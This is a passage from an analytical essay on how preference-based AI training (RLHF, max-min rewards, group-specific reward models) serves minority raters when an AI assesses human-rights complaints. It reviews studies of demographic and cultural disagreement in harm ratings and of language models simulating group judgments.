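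The paper calls this an impossibility result. It establishes that one reward can't equal two different rewards, but any single system has to disappoint somebody when groups want opposite findings, even a system trained to be fair to both. The bound also doesn't cover every outvoted group. If a second minority judges exactly as the first does, neither is further from the majority group than the other, so $\varepsilon$ is zero for both and the bound guarantees nothing about either, even though the majority group still outvotes them.

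### Training for the worst-served group

Having learned separate rewards, Chakraborty and colleagues combine them by the *max-min rule*: choose the outcome that leaves the worst-served group as well served as possible. The system $\pi$ should maximise

$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each round of training scores the system's current answers with every group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest average score, and adjusts the system slightly towards that group's reward. Once that group has gained enough that another has the lowest average score, the next adjustments favour the other group.

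In the paper's small test, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Max-min training could suit both groups because a review can be positive and short at once, but when one group judges that a right was violated and another judges that it wasn't, no verdict can suit both.

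A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. As the ratio of the two groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's preferences fell from 70.4% to 42%. GPT-4 also compared the finished systems' answers with the original model's, using the smaller group's standards. It rated the max-min system's answers better 60% of the time, against 45% for a system using a single reward model trained on the 10:1 mix. However, the group models seem to have been trained on evenly split raters, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on an even split, which scored 52%.

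An under-represented group can't expect to supply half the data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that max-min needed a minority share of about 20% to approach parity. A separate reward model learns only from its own group's data, so its error shrinks with the square root of that group's sample size. If the group supplies a tenth of the data, the bound on the error is about three times as large as it would be if the model could use all the data. The system may then optimize for a poor estimate of the group's judgments.

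Their remedy is to learn one set of features from everybody and give each group its own weights on those features. In symbols, $\theta_u=Bw_u$, with $B$ shared. They assume that developers know the groups. In their version of the film task, the majority wants short reviews and the minority mostly wants positive ones. In a task on school mathematics, the majority mostly wants brevity and the minority mostly wants guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A max-min system that knew the true rewards scored 0.81 on films and 0.41 on mathematics.

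| Minority share of data | Films, max-min | Films, shared features | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared features helped the smallest minorities on both tasks, but in mathematics they did worse than plain max-min once the minority reached 15%. Borrowing from the majority's data helps when a group has little of its own, but it can hurt once the group has more. It would probably help least with a harm that majority raters don't notice, since most of the data would contain little about it.

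Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, looked only at the reward model. They simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones, and generated 971 comparisons. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of the choices correctly, and its accuracy differed by 15.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-served groups. When they clustered the raters by the answers they preferred and trained a reward model for each cluster, accuracy rose to 67.9% and the gap fell to 9.6 points.

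They blame the original gap on the majority's dominance and label one group the majority, although all three groups were the same size. The single model also did worse than guessing, which would get half of the choices right, so the separate models were compared against a weak baseline. The experiment does suggest that averaging incompatible tastes can serve everybody badly even without a majority.

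The experiments in all three papers used simulated preferences, mostly about length and style. They give some reason to think that separate models can recover differences between groups that are lost when their judgments are pooled, but they provide no evidence about how real groups judge rights complaints.

### A coin toss between two groups

For the example complaint, we can measure how well a finding serves a group by the share of its raters who agree with it.

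| Outcome | Minority's agreement | Majority group's agreement | Worst-served group gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Violation | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the system must give a fixed finding, the max-min rule requires "violation", because the worst-served group's agreement is then 0.3 instead of 0.1. If the system can use a lottery, it finds a violation with some probability $v$. The minority's expected agreement is then $0.1+0.8v$ and the majority's is $0.7-0.4v$. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $v=0.5$.

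Whenever two groups' majorities disagree, the best lottery is a fair coin toss, even if one group is tiny or has only a slim majority. A fair coin gives every group an expected agreement of 0.5, whatever its members think. Weighting the coin toward either answer lowers expected agreement for the groups whose majorities favor the other answer.

Pooled training already resembles a lottery, according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that if the training questions match those the system will face, the system affects people's welfare on average as if it picked a random rater for each question and copied that rater's answer. In the example, this means finding a violation 36% of the time, before a small $\beta$ makes the more likely answer even likelier.

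They also describe a compromise that maximises total welfare while keeping every group above a chosen floor. The max-min rule sets that floor as high as possible. Guaranteeing the minority an agreement of 0.3 requires $v=0.25$ and lowers average agreement across the pool from 0.64 to 0.57, while the coin toss lowers it to 0.50. On 2,387 real raters' preferences between chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that such floors removed the worst individual losses, but average welfare fell as they raised the floor.

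A court can't adopt either lottery. In 2007 the Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge, James Michael Shull, who had tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas. His misconduct also included ordering a woman to drop her trousers, according to Associated Press' *Judge Removed for Deciding Case With Coin Toss* (2015). Bdaily's *Judge sacked after coin toss verdict* (2007) quotes the court's objection that such a toss suggests courts subject people to "games of chance" without regard to evidence or law.

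A finding is a claim that something happened and that the law forbids it, and a coin toss has no bearing on either. This makes it different from something people can't share, such as the last place at a school, which a lottery can be a fair way to allocate. If a coin decided findings, two prisoners from the same cell could get opposite results, and the court could not give the loser a reason. The toss would also end the equality between the groups, because half the time the minority would be back at 0.1.

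### Vetoes, thresholds and referrals

Other rules produce a finding, or a decision to ask somebody, without randomness. They lead to different mistakes, so comparing them requires assumptions about both genuine and unfounded complaints.

Suppose that a group-conditioned model gives each group's finding on 1,000 complaints, of which 300 are genuine. The affected group's model finds a violation in 90% of the genuine complaints and 40% of the unfounded ones. The majority group's model finds a violation in 30% of the genuine complaints and 5% of the unfounded ones. Suppose also that the two models' errors are independent within each kind of complaint, and that a human judge who reviews a complaint is right nine times in ten.

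| Rule | Genuine violations missed, of 300 | Unfounded complaints upheld, of 700 | Sent to a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority group | 210 | 35 | 0 |
| Either group can veto "no violation" | 21 | 301 | 0 |
| Either group can veto "violation" | 219 | 14 | 0 |
| Refer to a judge when the groups split | 41 | 43 | 485 |

A *group veto* protects only against errors in the finding it blocks. If either group can block "no violation", the system misses few genuine violations but upholds 43% of the unfounded complaints. Compared with following the majority group, this veto prevents 189 missed violations and adds 266 wrong findings. It is worth having if missing a violation is at least 1.4 times as bad as wrongly finding one. If only 100 of the 1,000 complaints were genuine, missing a violation would have to be at least 5.4 times as bad. Giving more groups a veto also increases wrong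 findings. If ten groups had one, and each independently saw a violation in just 5% of unfounded complaints, the system would uphold 40% of those complaints.

Wrong findings also harm people. A prisoner whose genuine complaint fails stays in the cell. A state wrongly found to have violated someone's rights can usually afford the compensation, but a prison officer or a small employer may lose a career over the same mistake.

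A developer could instead keep the pooled score and *lower the threshold* for a violation. If a missed violation costs $C_m$ and a wrong finding costs $C_f$, the expected cost is lowest when the system finds a violation whenever its probability exceeds

$$t=\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}.$$

If missing a violation is twice as bad as wrongly finding one, the threshold is one third, and the example's 36% is just above it. But 36% is the share of raters who see a violation, which may not equal the probability that one occurred. The pool in which no one in the minority sees a violation would also exceed the threshold. A lower threshold helps complainants in general but gives no particular help to a group that the majority misunderstands.

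*Referral* makes far fewer errors in total but requires 485 reviews. If a review carries a loss of $h$, it is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of a violation lies between $h/C_m$ and $1-h/C_f$. With $C_m=2$, $C_f=1$ and $h=0.2$, this range is 10% to 80%, so a busy court would need many judges or would have to set $h$ higher. Referral also fails on complaints that both groups misjudge. In the table, 21 of the 41 missed violations are cases where neither group saw a violation, and no judge reviewed them.

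The system could also *report the split* without making a finding of its own, telling the judge that 90% of the affected group and 30% of everyone else would probably see a violation. The judge must still decide how much weight to give each figure, considering how many raters it is based on, and might ignore the smaller group or defer to it without examining the facts. Reporting works well with referral, because judges with hundreds of split cases need to know where the groups disagree. For advisory systems, this combination looks better than a veto or the max-min rule. It doesn't help a platform that removes posts automatically and has nobody to review them.

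### When the least satisfied group wants to restrict others

Max-min protects the minority in the example because that minority happens to have the stronger view. Let $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest shares of any group that see a violation. A finding of "violation" leaves the worst-served group with $a_{\min}$, and "no violation" leaves it with $1-a_{\max}$. The rule for fixed findings therefore chooses "violation" exactly when

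$$a_{\min}+a_{\max}>1.$$

In the example, the sum is $0.3+0.9=1.2$. If only 65% of the minority had seen a violation, the sum would have been 0.95 and the minority would have lost. The result depends only on the two most extreme groups, whatever their size, and the more united of the two wins.

Suppose a hotel turns away a gay couple. Gay raters make up a tenth of the pool, and 80% of them see a violation. The general public makes up eight tenths, and 70% of them see one. The remaining tenth belong to a group that objects to homosexuality, and only 5% of them see one. A pooled majority of 64.5% would find a violation. The max-min rule finds none, because at least 20% of every group agrees with that verdict, while only 5% of the objecting group agrees that there was a violation. This overrules most gay raters and most of the general public in favor of the people who want the couple kept out.

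A proof by Mukherjee and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Under their assumptions, the worst-served group in max-min training is the one whose ideal distribution of answers is the most spread out, regardless of how much each group stands to lose. In the original example, that is the majority, which splits 70 to 30, rather than the minority, which splits 90 to 10.

Defenders of the rule can answer that a developer should measure what people have at stake rather than whether they agree. John Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with max-min reasoning, applied it to social and economic inequalities and gave equal basic liberties priority over it. On his view, someone who dislikes a neighbour's freedom isn't badly off in the sense that matters. By that standard, the couple lose a room and their equal standing as customers, while the objectors lose very little. But raters' comparisons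 don't record stakes, so somebody would have to decide how much each group stands to lose, which is much of what a court would have to decide in ruling on the complaint.

The asymmetric rule that *Bayev* suggests, under which raters can't cancel a legally recognised violation, would protect the couple wherever the law is clear. Where the law is unclear, the developer could count only the groups whose rights are at stake, which brings back the affected-group priority of Fleisig and colleagues. If only one group is affected, there is no minimum to take, so the system follows that group's finding. On the 1,000 complaints above, the system would then miss 30 genuine violations and uphold 280 unfounded complaints.

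## Do under-represented raters judge harm differently?

Most of the calculations so far are based on the assumption that 90% of minority raters see a violation but only 30% of majority-group raters do. If 36% of each group saw one, the pooled figure would be the same, but no finding would change if a developer recruited more minority raters, reserved jury seats for them or trained a separate model on their judgments. Those who would train on human rights law could still object that opinion is the wrong standard, but the objection that the pool left the minority out would no longer apply.

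Whether groups do judge differently is an empirical question. Researchers have studied it mainly by asking people how harmful, offensive or unsafe something is.

### Traits that explain 2% of the ratings

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that the differences are small. The study recruited 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with trafficking children. The team chose mostly borderline prompts to leave room for disagreement. It also recorded raters' demographic details and surveyed their values, morality and empathy.

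These traits explained 2.3% of the *variance* in the ratings, meaning the ratings' spread around their average. Including combinations of traits, such as political views together with experience of online abuse, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they concerned self-harm or crime, explained 27.3%. The statistical procedure, which kept only useful predictors, dropped race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion. Raters who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher scores.

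This suggests that replacing some raters with people of another race would barely change the average score. But the analysis coded race only as "White" or "other", because most of the raters were white. If two minority groups differed from white raters in opposite directions, their differences would cancel out.

The 2.3% and 6.9% figures also describe only a rater's overall strictness. In both analyses, a trait raises or lowers a person's scores by the same amount on every prompt. A group that scored half the prompts 20 points higher than everyone else and the other half 20 points lower would appear no different.

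In a further analysis, Li and colleagues let the effect of raters' traits vary with the type of content. Race now affected how people scored prompts about child harm, crime and self-harm, and raters who weren't straight gave more weight to discrimination. These effects were tiny, less than 0.04 of a standard deviation for a typical difference in trait and content. This supports the view that the differences are small, although each category covers many prompts, and a category's average can hide disagreement about a single prompt.

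Individual raters evidently differed in lasting ways that their race, age and politics mostly don't explain. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a person's scores on 100 prompts, its predictions for the other 50 were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 points when they showed it the average scores of all the raters instead. The tests of modelled jurors also showed such individual differences.

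### Images that one group flags and others pass

*DIVE*, a dataset of judgments about AI-generated images, gives stronger evidence that groups differ. To build it, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025) recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, spread almost evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Between 20 and 30 of them judged each of 1,000 images alongside its prompt. They rated from 0 to 4 how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

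To see whether members of a group share a view, the researchers used a *group association index*:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{agreement among the group's members}}{\text{agreement between members and outsiders}}.$$

Both parts of the fraction are corrected for chance. On each, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. An index of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. The index was 1.12 for Black raters overall, 1.29 for Black millennials (aged 28 to 43) and 1.38 for Black members of Generation Z (18 to 27). It was only 1.06 for Black raters aged 44 and over, and that difference from 1 could easily be due to chance.

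Of the 41 groups and combinations of groups in the results, only those first three had an index that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Even in those three, raters did not agree much with each other. The 1.38 comes from dividing a low within-group agreement of 0.326 by an agreement with outsiders of 0.235. Latino and East Asian raters of 44 and over had indices of 0.83, so they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. A jury seat described only by ethnicity may therefore add a distinct shared view for some groups but not for others.

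Members of a group can agree with each other and also with everyone else, so Rastogi and colleagues also simulated ordinary safety checks. They drew five raters from one group and five from the rest of the pool, averaged each set's scores, and noted which images only the group rated unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images noted in at least half the draws. On the 450 images chosen for possible bias, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 images (about 5% or 6%) that other raters passed.

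That percentage would probably be lower for everyday images, because the team took its images from a contest in which people tried to make image generators produce unsafe pictures, and gave priority to those on which earlier raters had disagreed. DIVE is therefore useful for finding disagreements, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

The groups' average scores differed too. When asked how harmful an image was to them, Black raters averaged 1.2 and white raters 0.77. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for Generation Z compared with the oldest raters.

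Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that groups can also use a rating scale differently without seeing harm differently. One rater's 3 may express the same concern as another's 2, and some people use only the ends of a scale. I doubt this explains the whole gap between Black and white raters, because the same people used the same scale to rate how harmful others would find the images, and the gap on that question was 0.20 instead of 0.43. A habit of giving high scores should have affected both answers about equally.

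### Different values or a misread question

Raters can disagree because they value different things or because they understood the task differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to tell these causes apart by working out the unstated rules behind people's judgments. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each judged safe or unsafe by the same 123 people. They listed what was present in each conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject by the chatbot. Then they fitted simple rules to the judgments, of the form "unsafe if this and that are both present", and compared the rules of different raters and groups.

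Most demographic groups had rules that picked out conversations the majority had called safe. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature before changing the subject. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters judged this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less judged it safe.

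Other disagreements had nothing to do with values. Raters were instructed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user had said something offensive. The instructions were also unclear about whether a chatbot that dodges an offensive remark has done enough, so raters decided for themselves. Clearer instructions would remove disagreements like these, so it makes sense to try that before recruiting new raters.

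The rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe, so a group that is more lenient than the majority lacks some of the majority's rules. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that whatever any group finds harmful stays flagged. In effect, this lets any group veto a "safe" label, with the same risk of false alarms. It also ignores lenient groups, because a missing rule doesn't change the combined list.

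### How a small average can hide a sharp split

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight datasets of ratings for safety, hate speech, stereotypes and similar harms, and found both small average differences and sharp disagreements in the same data. They grouped raters' countries by culture, using a map based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values.

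On average, a rater's cultural zone accounted for about 5% of the differences in how strict raters were overall, as did age, gender and ethnicity together. Culture still improved predictions in six of the eight datasets after the researchers allowed for demographics. The 5% figures aren't comparable with the 2.3% from the chatbot prompts, which was a share of all the variance in the ratings, including differences between prompts.

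They then divided the cultural map into four quadrants and looked for individual items that most people in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items fit this description. In DIVE, culture accounted for only 2.6% of the differences in raters' strictness, yet 13.9% of the images were unsafe to exactly one quadrant.

In a typical example, a comment on the Roman Catholic Church began with the word "Disgusting!" All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

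Suppose the pool of 90 majority-group and ten minority raters judges 100 complaints. The two groups split as before on five of them and judge alike on the other 95.

| Complaints | Minority raters who see a violation | Majority-group raters who see one | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 that split | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| The other 95 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Average of all 100 | 38.7% | 35.7% | 36% |

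If a minority makes up a share $s$ of the pool, the groups' rates differ by $d$, and a share $\bar p$ of the whole pool sees a violation, then group membership explains this fraction of the variance on a single complaint:

$$\frac{s(1-s)\,d^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

On a complaint that splits the groups, $s=0.1$, $d=0.6$ and $\bar p=0.36$, so group membership explains 14% of the variance. Even when the groups disagree by 90% to 30%, most of the variance is within them, partly because the minority is so small. Across all 100 complaints, the share explained falls to 0.7%. In an analysis that compares only the groups' overall averages, 38.7% and 35.7%, it would be 0.035%. Such an analysis would almost certainly drop group membership as a predictor, as the analysis of chatbot prompts dropped race.

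Looking at each complaint separately gives a very different result, provided that all 100 raters judged it. On five of the 100 complaints, at least nine of the ten minority raters are among the 36 who see a violation. If the groups judged alike, this would happen by chance only about once in 2,750 complaints. But many datasets have only about five raters per item. A random five from this pool would include no minority rater 58% of the time, and nobody could then detect the difference between the groups.

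The five complaints may also matter more than their number suggests. Suppose the minority brings ten of the 100 complaints, including these five. The developer could truthfully report that majorities of both groups agree on 95% of complaints, even though the system rejects half of the minority's own complaints against the judgment of nearly all minority raters. People don't bring complaints at random, so items that divide raters could be rare in a general dataset but common in a court's caseload.

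DIVE provides some support for the idea that groups disagree most on the cases that matter most. Differences between ethnic groups stood out on the images about bias, the category closest to discrimination. But this pattern isn't guaranteed, and groups could just as well disagree on matters of taste and agree about torture.

Chance also inflates the 10% figure. The method of Saakyan and colleagues accepts a quadrant with as few as three raters. If two quadrants supplied five raters each, and all ten had the same 20% chance of calling an item unsafe, I calculate that the method would still report a cultural split on about 9% of such items. Most of the datasets have more raters per item, which reduces the problem. With a stricter threshold, the false alarms in my example fall to 1% and the share found in the real data falls to about 3%. The 3% figure is safer, and the researchers call their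 results a rough estimate.

Adding raters from under-represented cultures is also different from adding members of the affected group. One item in the reanalysis was a comment wishing Uganda well in its fight against "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, but only one of five from secular, survival-oriented countries did. Gay people are a minority in both sets of countries. Adding raters from the second set would make the pool more representative of the world but less likely to call the comment harmful.

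### What a study of rights findings would need

All of these studies measured harm, offence or safety. In none of them did raters decide whether a state or an employer had violated a person's rights, and the two kinds of judgment can differ. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, read the 5,372 comments that raters had left on the DIVE images. For a picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint, 28 responses gave violence as the reason it might be harmful, often because the paint looked like blood. Others objected to distorted faces. These are reasonable answers to a question about harm, but nobody's rights are at stake. Conversely, a dull administrative rule can breach someone's rights without offending any rater who reads it.

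The gap between groups could be smaller for rights findings, because everyone applies the same legal standard. It could also be larger, if people need more experience to recognise a violation than to recognise a picture of blood.

Data that could answer this question are hard to find. Saakyan and colleagues reviewed 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where the raters came from. None of these datasets includes findings on rights violations. Their search used the terms "culture", "dataset" and "safety", so it could have missed a dataset about rights. The human rights benchmarks described earlier used far too few raters to compare groups.

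To settle the question, a study could start with 200 complaints that a court has already decided, half of them violations. Researchers would give every rater the same agreed facts and legal standard, then ask for a finding and the words of the standard that decided it. For some complaints, they would also write a second version, changing only the complainant's group. If minority raters saw more violations than other raters only when the complainant belonged to their own group, that would suggest loyalty. If they saw more in both versions, they would probably be noticing something about the treatment itself.

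Each group, including the complainants' own groups, would need about 100 raters per complaint. The margin of error on the difference between two groups would then be about 14 percentage points, small enough to detect a split like the one in the example and many smaller ones. Raters would judge some complaints twice, weeks apart, to measure how much of the disagreement comes from raters' own inconsistency. They would also score how harmful the treatment was, to test whether the existing harm data help predict rights findings.

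The main result would be the number of complaints that split, not the average difference between groups. To estimate how many would split by chance, the researchers could shuffle the group labels among the raters many times and count the splits each time. If the real data contained no more splits than the shuffled data, the make-up of the pool would hardly matter, and the money for jury seats and separate models would be better spent on clearer instructions or more careful legal work.

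If the splits instead occurred mostly on complaints by the affected group, and the court had usually agreed with that group, developers would have good reason to stop relying on the pooled majority. If the court had usually rejected those complaints, the right response would be less clear. The affected group might be wrong, or the judges might have missed the same things as the majority-group raters and might later change their view, as the Strasbourg court did on recognising same-sex couples.

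## Can a model speak for people who are scarce in its data?

Collecting 100 judgments from every group on every complaint would cost far more than most developers spend. Anyone who reserves jury seats for a minority, or trains a separate model for each group, therefore has to predict most of the judgments that decide a case. Both methods assume that a model can make these predictions.

Five random raters often include nobody from a 10% minority, as the earlier example showed. In a large pool, the chance that $m$ random raters all come from outside the minority is $0.9^m$. The table shows how this chance falls as a developer adds raters.

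| Raters per complaint | No minority rater | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 14% | 82% |

A dataset needs at least two raters from a minority group to show whether members of the group agree with each other. Some datasets have very few raters per item. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an average of 3.1 people rated each chatbot answer. Extra raters don't help much if they have similar backgrounds. One hate speech dataset that Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed has about 18 raters per item, but 97% of them come from a single cultural zone. Only 9 of its 299 items had enough raters from at least two quadrants of the cultural map to allow a comparison.

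A system in use also has to judge complaints that no rater has read. It can only work from judgments of similar complaints, and few of those judgments come from the minority.

### Borrowing from other raters

In a grid with a row for each rater and a column for each complaint, most cells are blank. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) lists several ways to fill them in, including a separate model for each rater, a shared model with a separate output for each rater, and a list of numbers that represents each rater, as in jury learning. Another method is matrix factorisation, which *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses for comparison. It learns a list of numbers for each rater and each complaint, and predicts a rating from the two lists. Because it ignores the text, it has no information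 about a complaint that nobody has rated.

Except for fully separate models, these methods use what one rater said to predict another. If two raters agreed on 30 complaints, the model expects them to agree on the next one. This borrowing has the most influence where a group has little data of its own. In its simplest form, the model estimates a group's rate as

$$w\times(\text{group's own rate})+(1-w)\times(\text{pool's rate}),\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+k},$$

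where $n$ is the number of judgments from the group on this kind of complaint. The number $k$ is larger when groups usually judge alike. If their rates typically differ from the pool's 36% by about 11 percentage points, $k$ is about 20.

Suppose that 90% of the minority's judgments are "violation", as before. With five judgments, $w$ is 0.2 and the model's estimate of the minority's rate is 47%, which implies that most of the minority sees no violation. The estimate passes 50% at eight judgments and reaches 81% at 100.

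Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, and use it because it reduces the average error across all kinds of complaint. But it increases the error on complaints where a group really is unusual. In the earlier example, where two groups judged alike on 95 of 100 complaints, the model would learn from those 95 that minority raters judge like everybody else, and would apply that to the other five. SharedRep-RLHF, which learns shared features mostly from the majority's data, runs a similar risk.

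### Asking a language model to play the part

A developer who is short of minority raters can instead tell a language model to answer as a member of a minority group, which costs almost nothing. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities. They collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them, then checked which set each model's answers resembled more.

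When asked what life is like for the group, models playing a person with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people, so minorities weren't the only groups affected. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The models also gave less varied answers than people did, a problem the researchers call *flattening*. But the researchers found no such misportrayal when the models judged whether a message was toxic, the task closest to a rights finding.

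A later study, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), had 23 open models rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on five-point scales. It compared each model's probabilities for the five answers with the actual spread of a group's ratings. When chat-style models were told to answer as a Black rater, their offensiveness ratings were about 0.3 of a scale point further from those of Black raters than when they were given no identity.

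Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but models told to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by about 50% more than the real difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling a model to answer as a woman also raised its ratings. On politeness, naming a group often made the models' ratings more accurate, because they had started too low and almost any increase was an improvement. Only 5 of the 11 identities moved the ratings in the same direction as the group's real difference.

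A model told to judge as a member of a persecuted minority might likewise just answer "violation" more often. This would seem to protect the minority when complaints are genuine, but it would also uphold unfounded complaints.

The two studies suggest different causes. Wang and colleagues blame the original training text, in which outsiders write much of what mentions a group by name. In the 2026 study, naming a group generally helped models trained only on text, but made results worse after developers had tuned them to follow instructions. All four of the 2023 models had been tuned this way, so the earlier experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

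The most favourable results come from asking models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, instead of asking them to act as a member, as Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) did in *From Fallback to Frontline*. At least 50 members of the group had judged each comment themselves. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

This is useful, but the standard is low. If a group is evenly split, the share of "yes" answers among four randomly chosen members has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Women are also not scarce in most data. In a second dataset, the model's error grew as groups became more specific and was generally larger for less common groups. People did significantly better than most models at predicting which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently. Turning on a model's reasoning mode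 often made its estimates worse, apparently because it then applied a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say.

Training on real ratings doesn't reliably solve this either. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to predict whether most raters from each quadrant of the cultural map would call an item unsafe, and prompted two others to do the same. Only one dataset in this test covered all four quadrants, and on it none of the four models consistently did better than always predicting "unsafe".

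### Traits and track records

In the experiments that trained Llama 3 on individual raters, Orlikowski and colleagues found that a rater's own past judgments were a better predictor than a group label. On texts that divided people, telling the model which rater was answering also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one. This kind of model therefore preserves some of the disagreement that pooling removes.

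A model may need only a few of a person's past comments to predict their judgments. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts about social norms. Demographic details were the most useful type of self-disclosure, but five of a person's earlier comments on similar matters worked better. Those five also worked better than many or all of the person's posts.

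*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models up to eight of a rater's earlier judgments and asked them to predict new ones. In the best case, this raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points over the same kind of model with no information about the rater. The raters' spoken explanations of their choices helped most. However, people who often disagreed with the consensus were harder to predict, and a pooled label is already a poor substitute for their judgments.

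A developer could recruit a few minority raters and ask each for many judgments. This would make those individuals easier to model, but they might not be typical of their group. If 60% of a minority would see a violation, a majority of ten randomly recruited members would see one only 63% of the time, so even a perfect model of those ten would often get the group's view wrong.

### Minorities within minorities

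Members of a group that is scarce in the data can still disagree with each other. Ali and colleagues measured how much members of each group agreed on whether chatbot answers were toxic, again with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.44 among Black raters, 0.35 among white raters and 0.33 among conservatives. If a group-conditioned model outputs only "violation" for a minority that splits 60 to 40, it hides the dissenters' view, just as a pooled label hides the minority's.

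Sometimes the dispute is about who belongs to the group. Sandra Lovelace was born a Maliseet Indian in Canada and lost her legal status as an Indian when she married a man who wasn't one, though an Indian man who married an outsider kept his. In 1981 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated her right to enjoy her culture with other members of her community, because the law kept her from living on the reserve where she grew up. Recruiting only registered Indians as raters would have excluded her and every woman in her position, so none of the raters would have had the complaint they were judging.

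People who belong to several scarce groups are scarcer still. If a tenth of the pool belongs to an ethnic minority and a tenth of that minority is disabled, 95% of complaints with five random raters will have no rater who is both. Naming several identities in a prompt doesn't make up for this. The worst result in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues came from telling chat-style models to rate offensiveness as a Black woman. The researchers tested no more than two traits at once, because narrower groups had too few raters to compare with. They had also removed the sparsest categories, which left only men and women. It is therefore hardest to check whether a substitute works for the groups that most need one.

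Some people leave no data. Wang and colleagues mention cultures that rely on oral tradition and the 37% of the world's population who, by the figure they cite, have never used the internet. People who can't safely say which group they belong to leave no data either. A long history of one identifiable person's judgments is the best data for prediction, but it is also the most dangerous to that person if it leaks.

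### Three remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to pay for more raters from the scarce group. If raters are assigned at random, a developer would need 61 per complaint to be 95% sure of getting at least three from a 10% minority. Recruiting directly from the group requires only three, but someone has to find them. Extra raters improve the estimate of the group's view, but they don't necessarily give the group more votes, because the developer can still choose how much weight the group gets.

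A small number of human ratings can help correct a model's estimate of a group's judgments. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) had a language model rate every text, collected human ratings on some of them, and used the model's errors on those texts to correct its average rating for each group. For instance, if minority raters see violations 20 percentage points more often than the model predicted, its estimate of 50% for that group becomes 70%.

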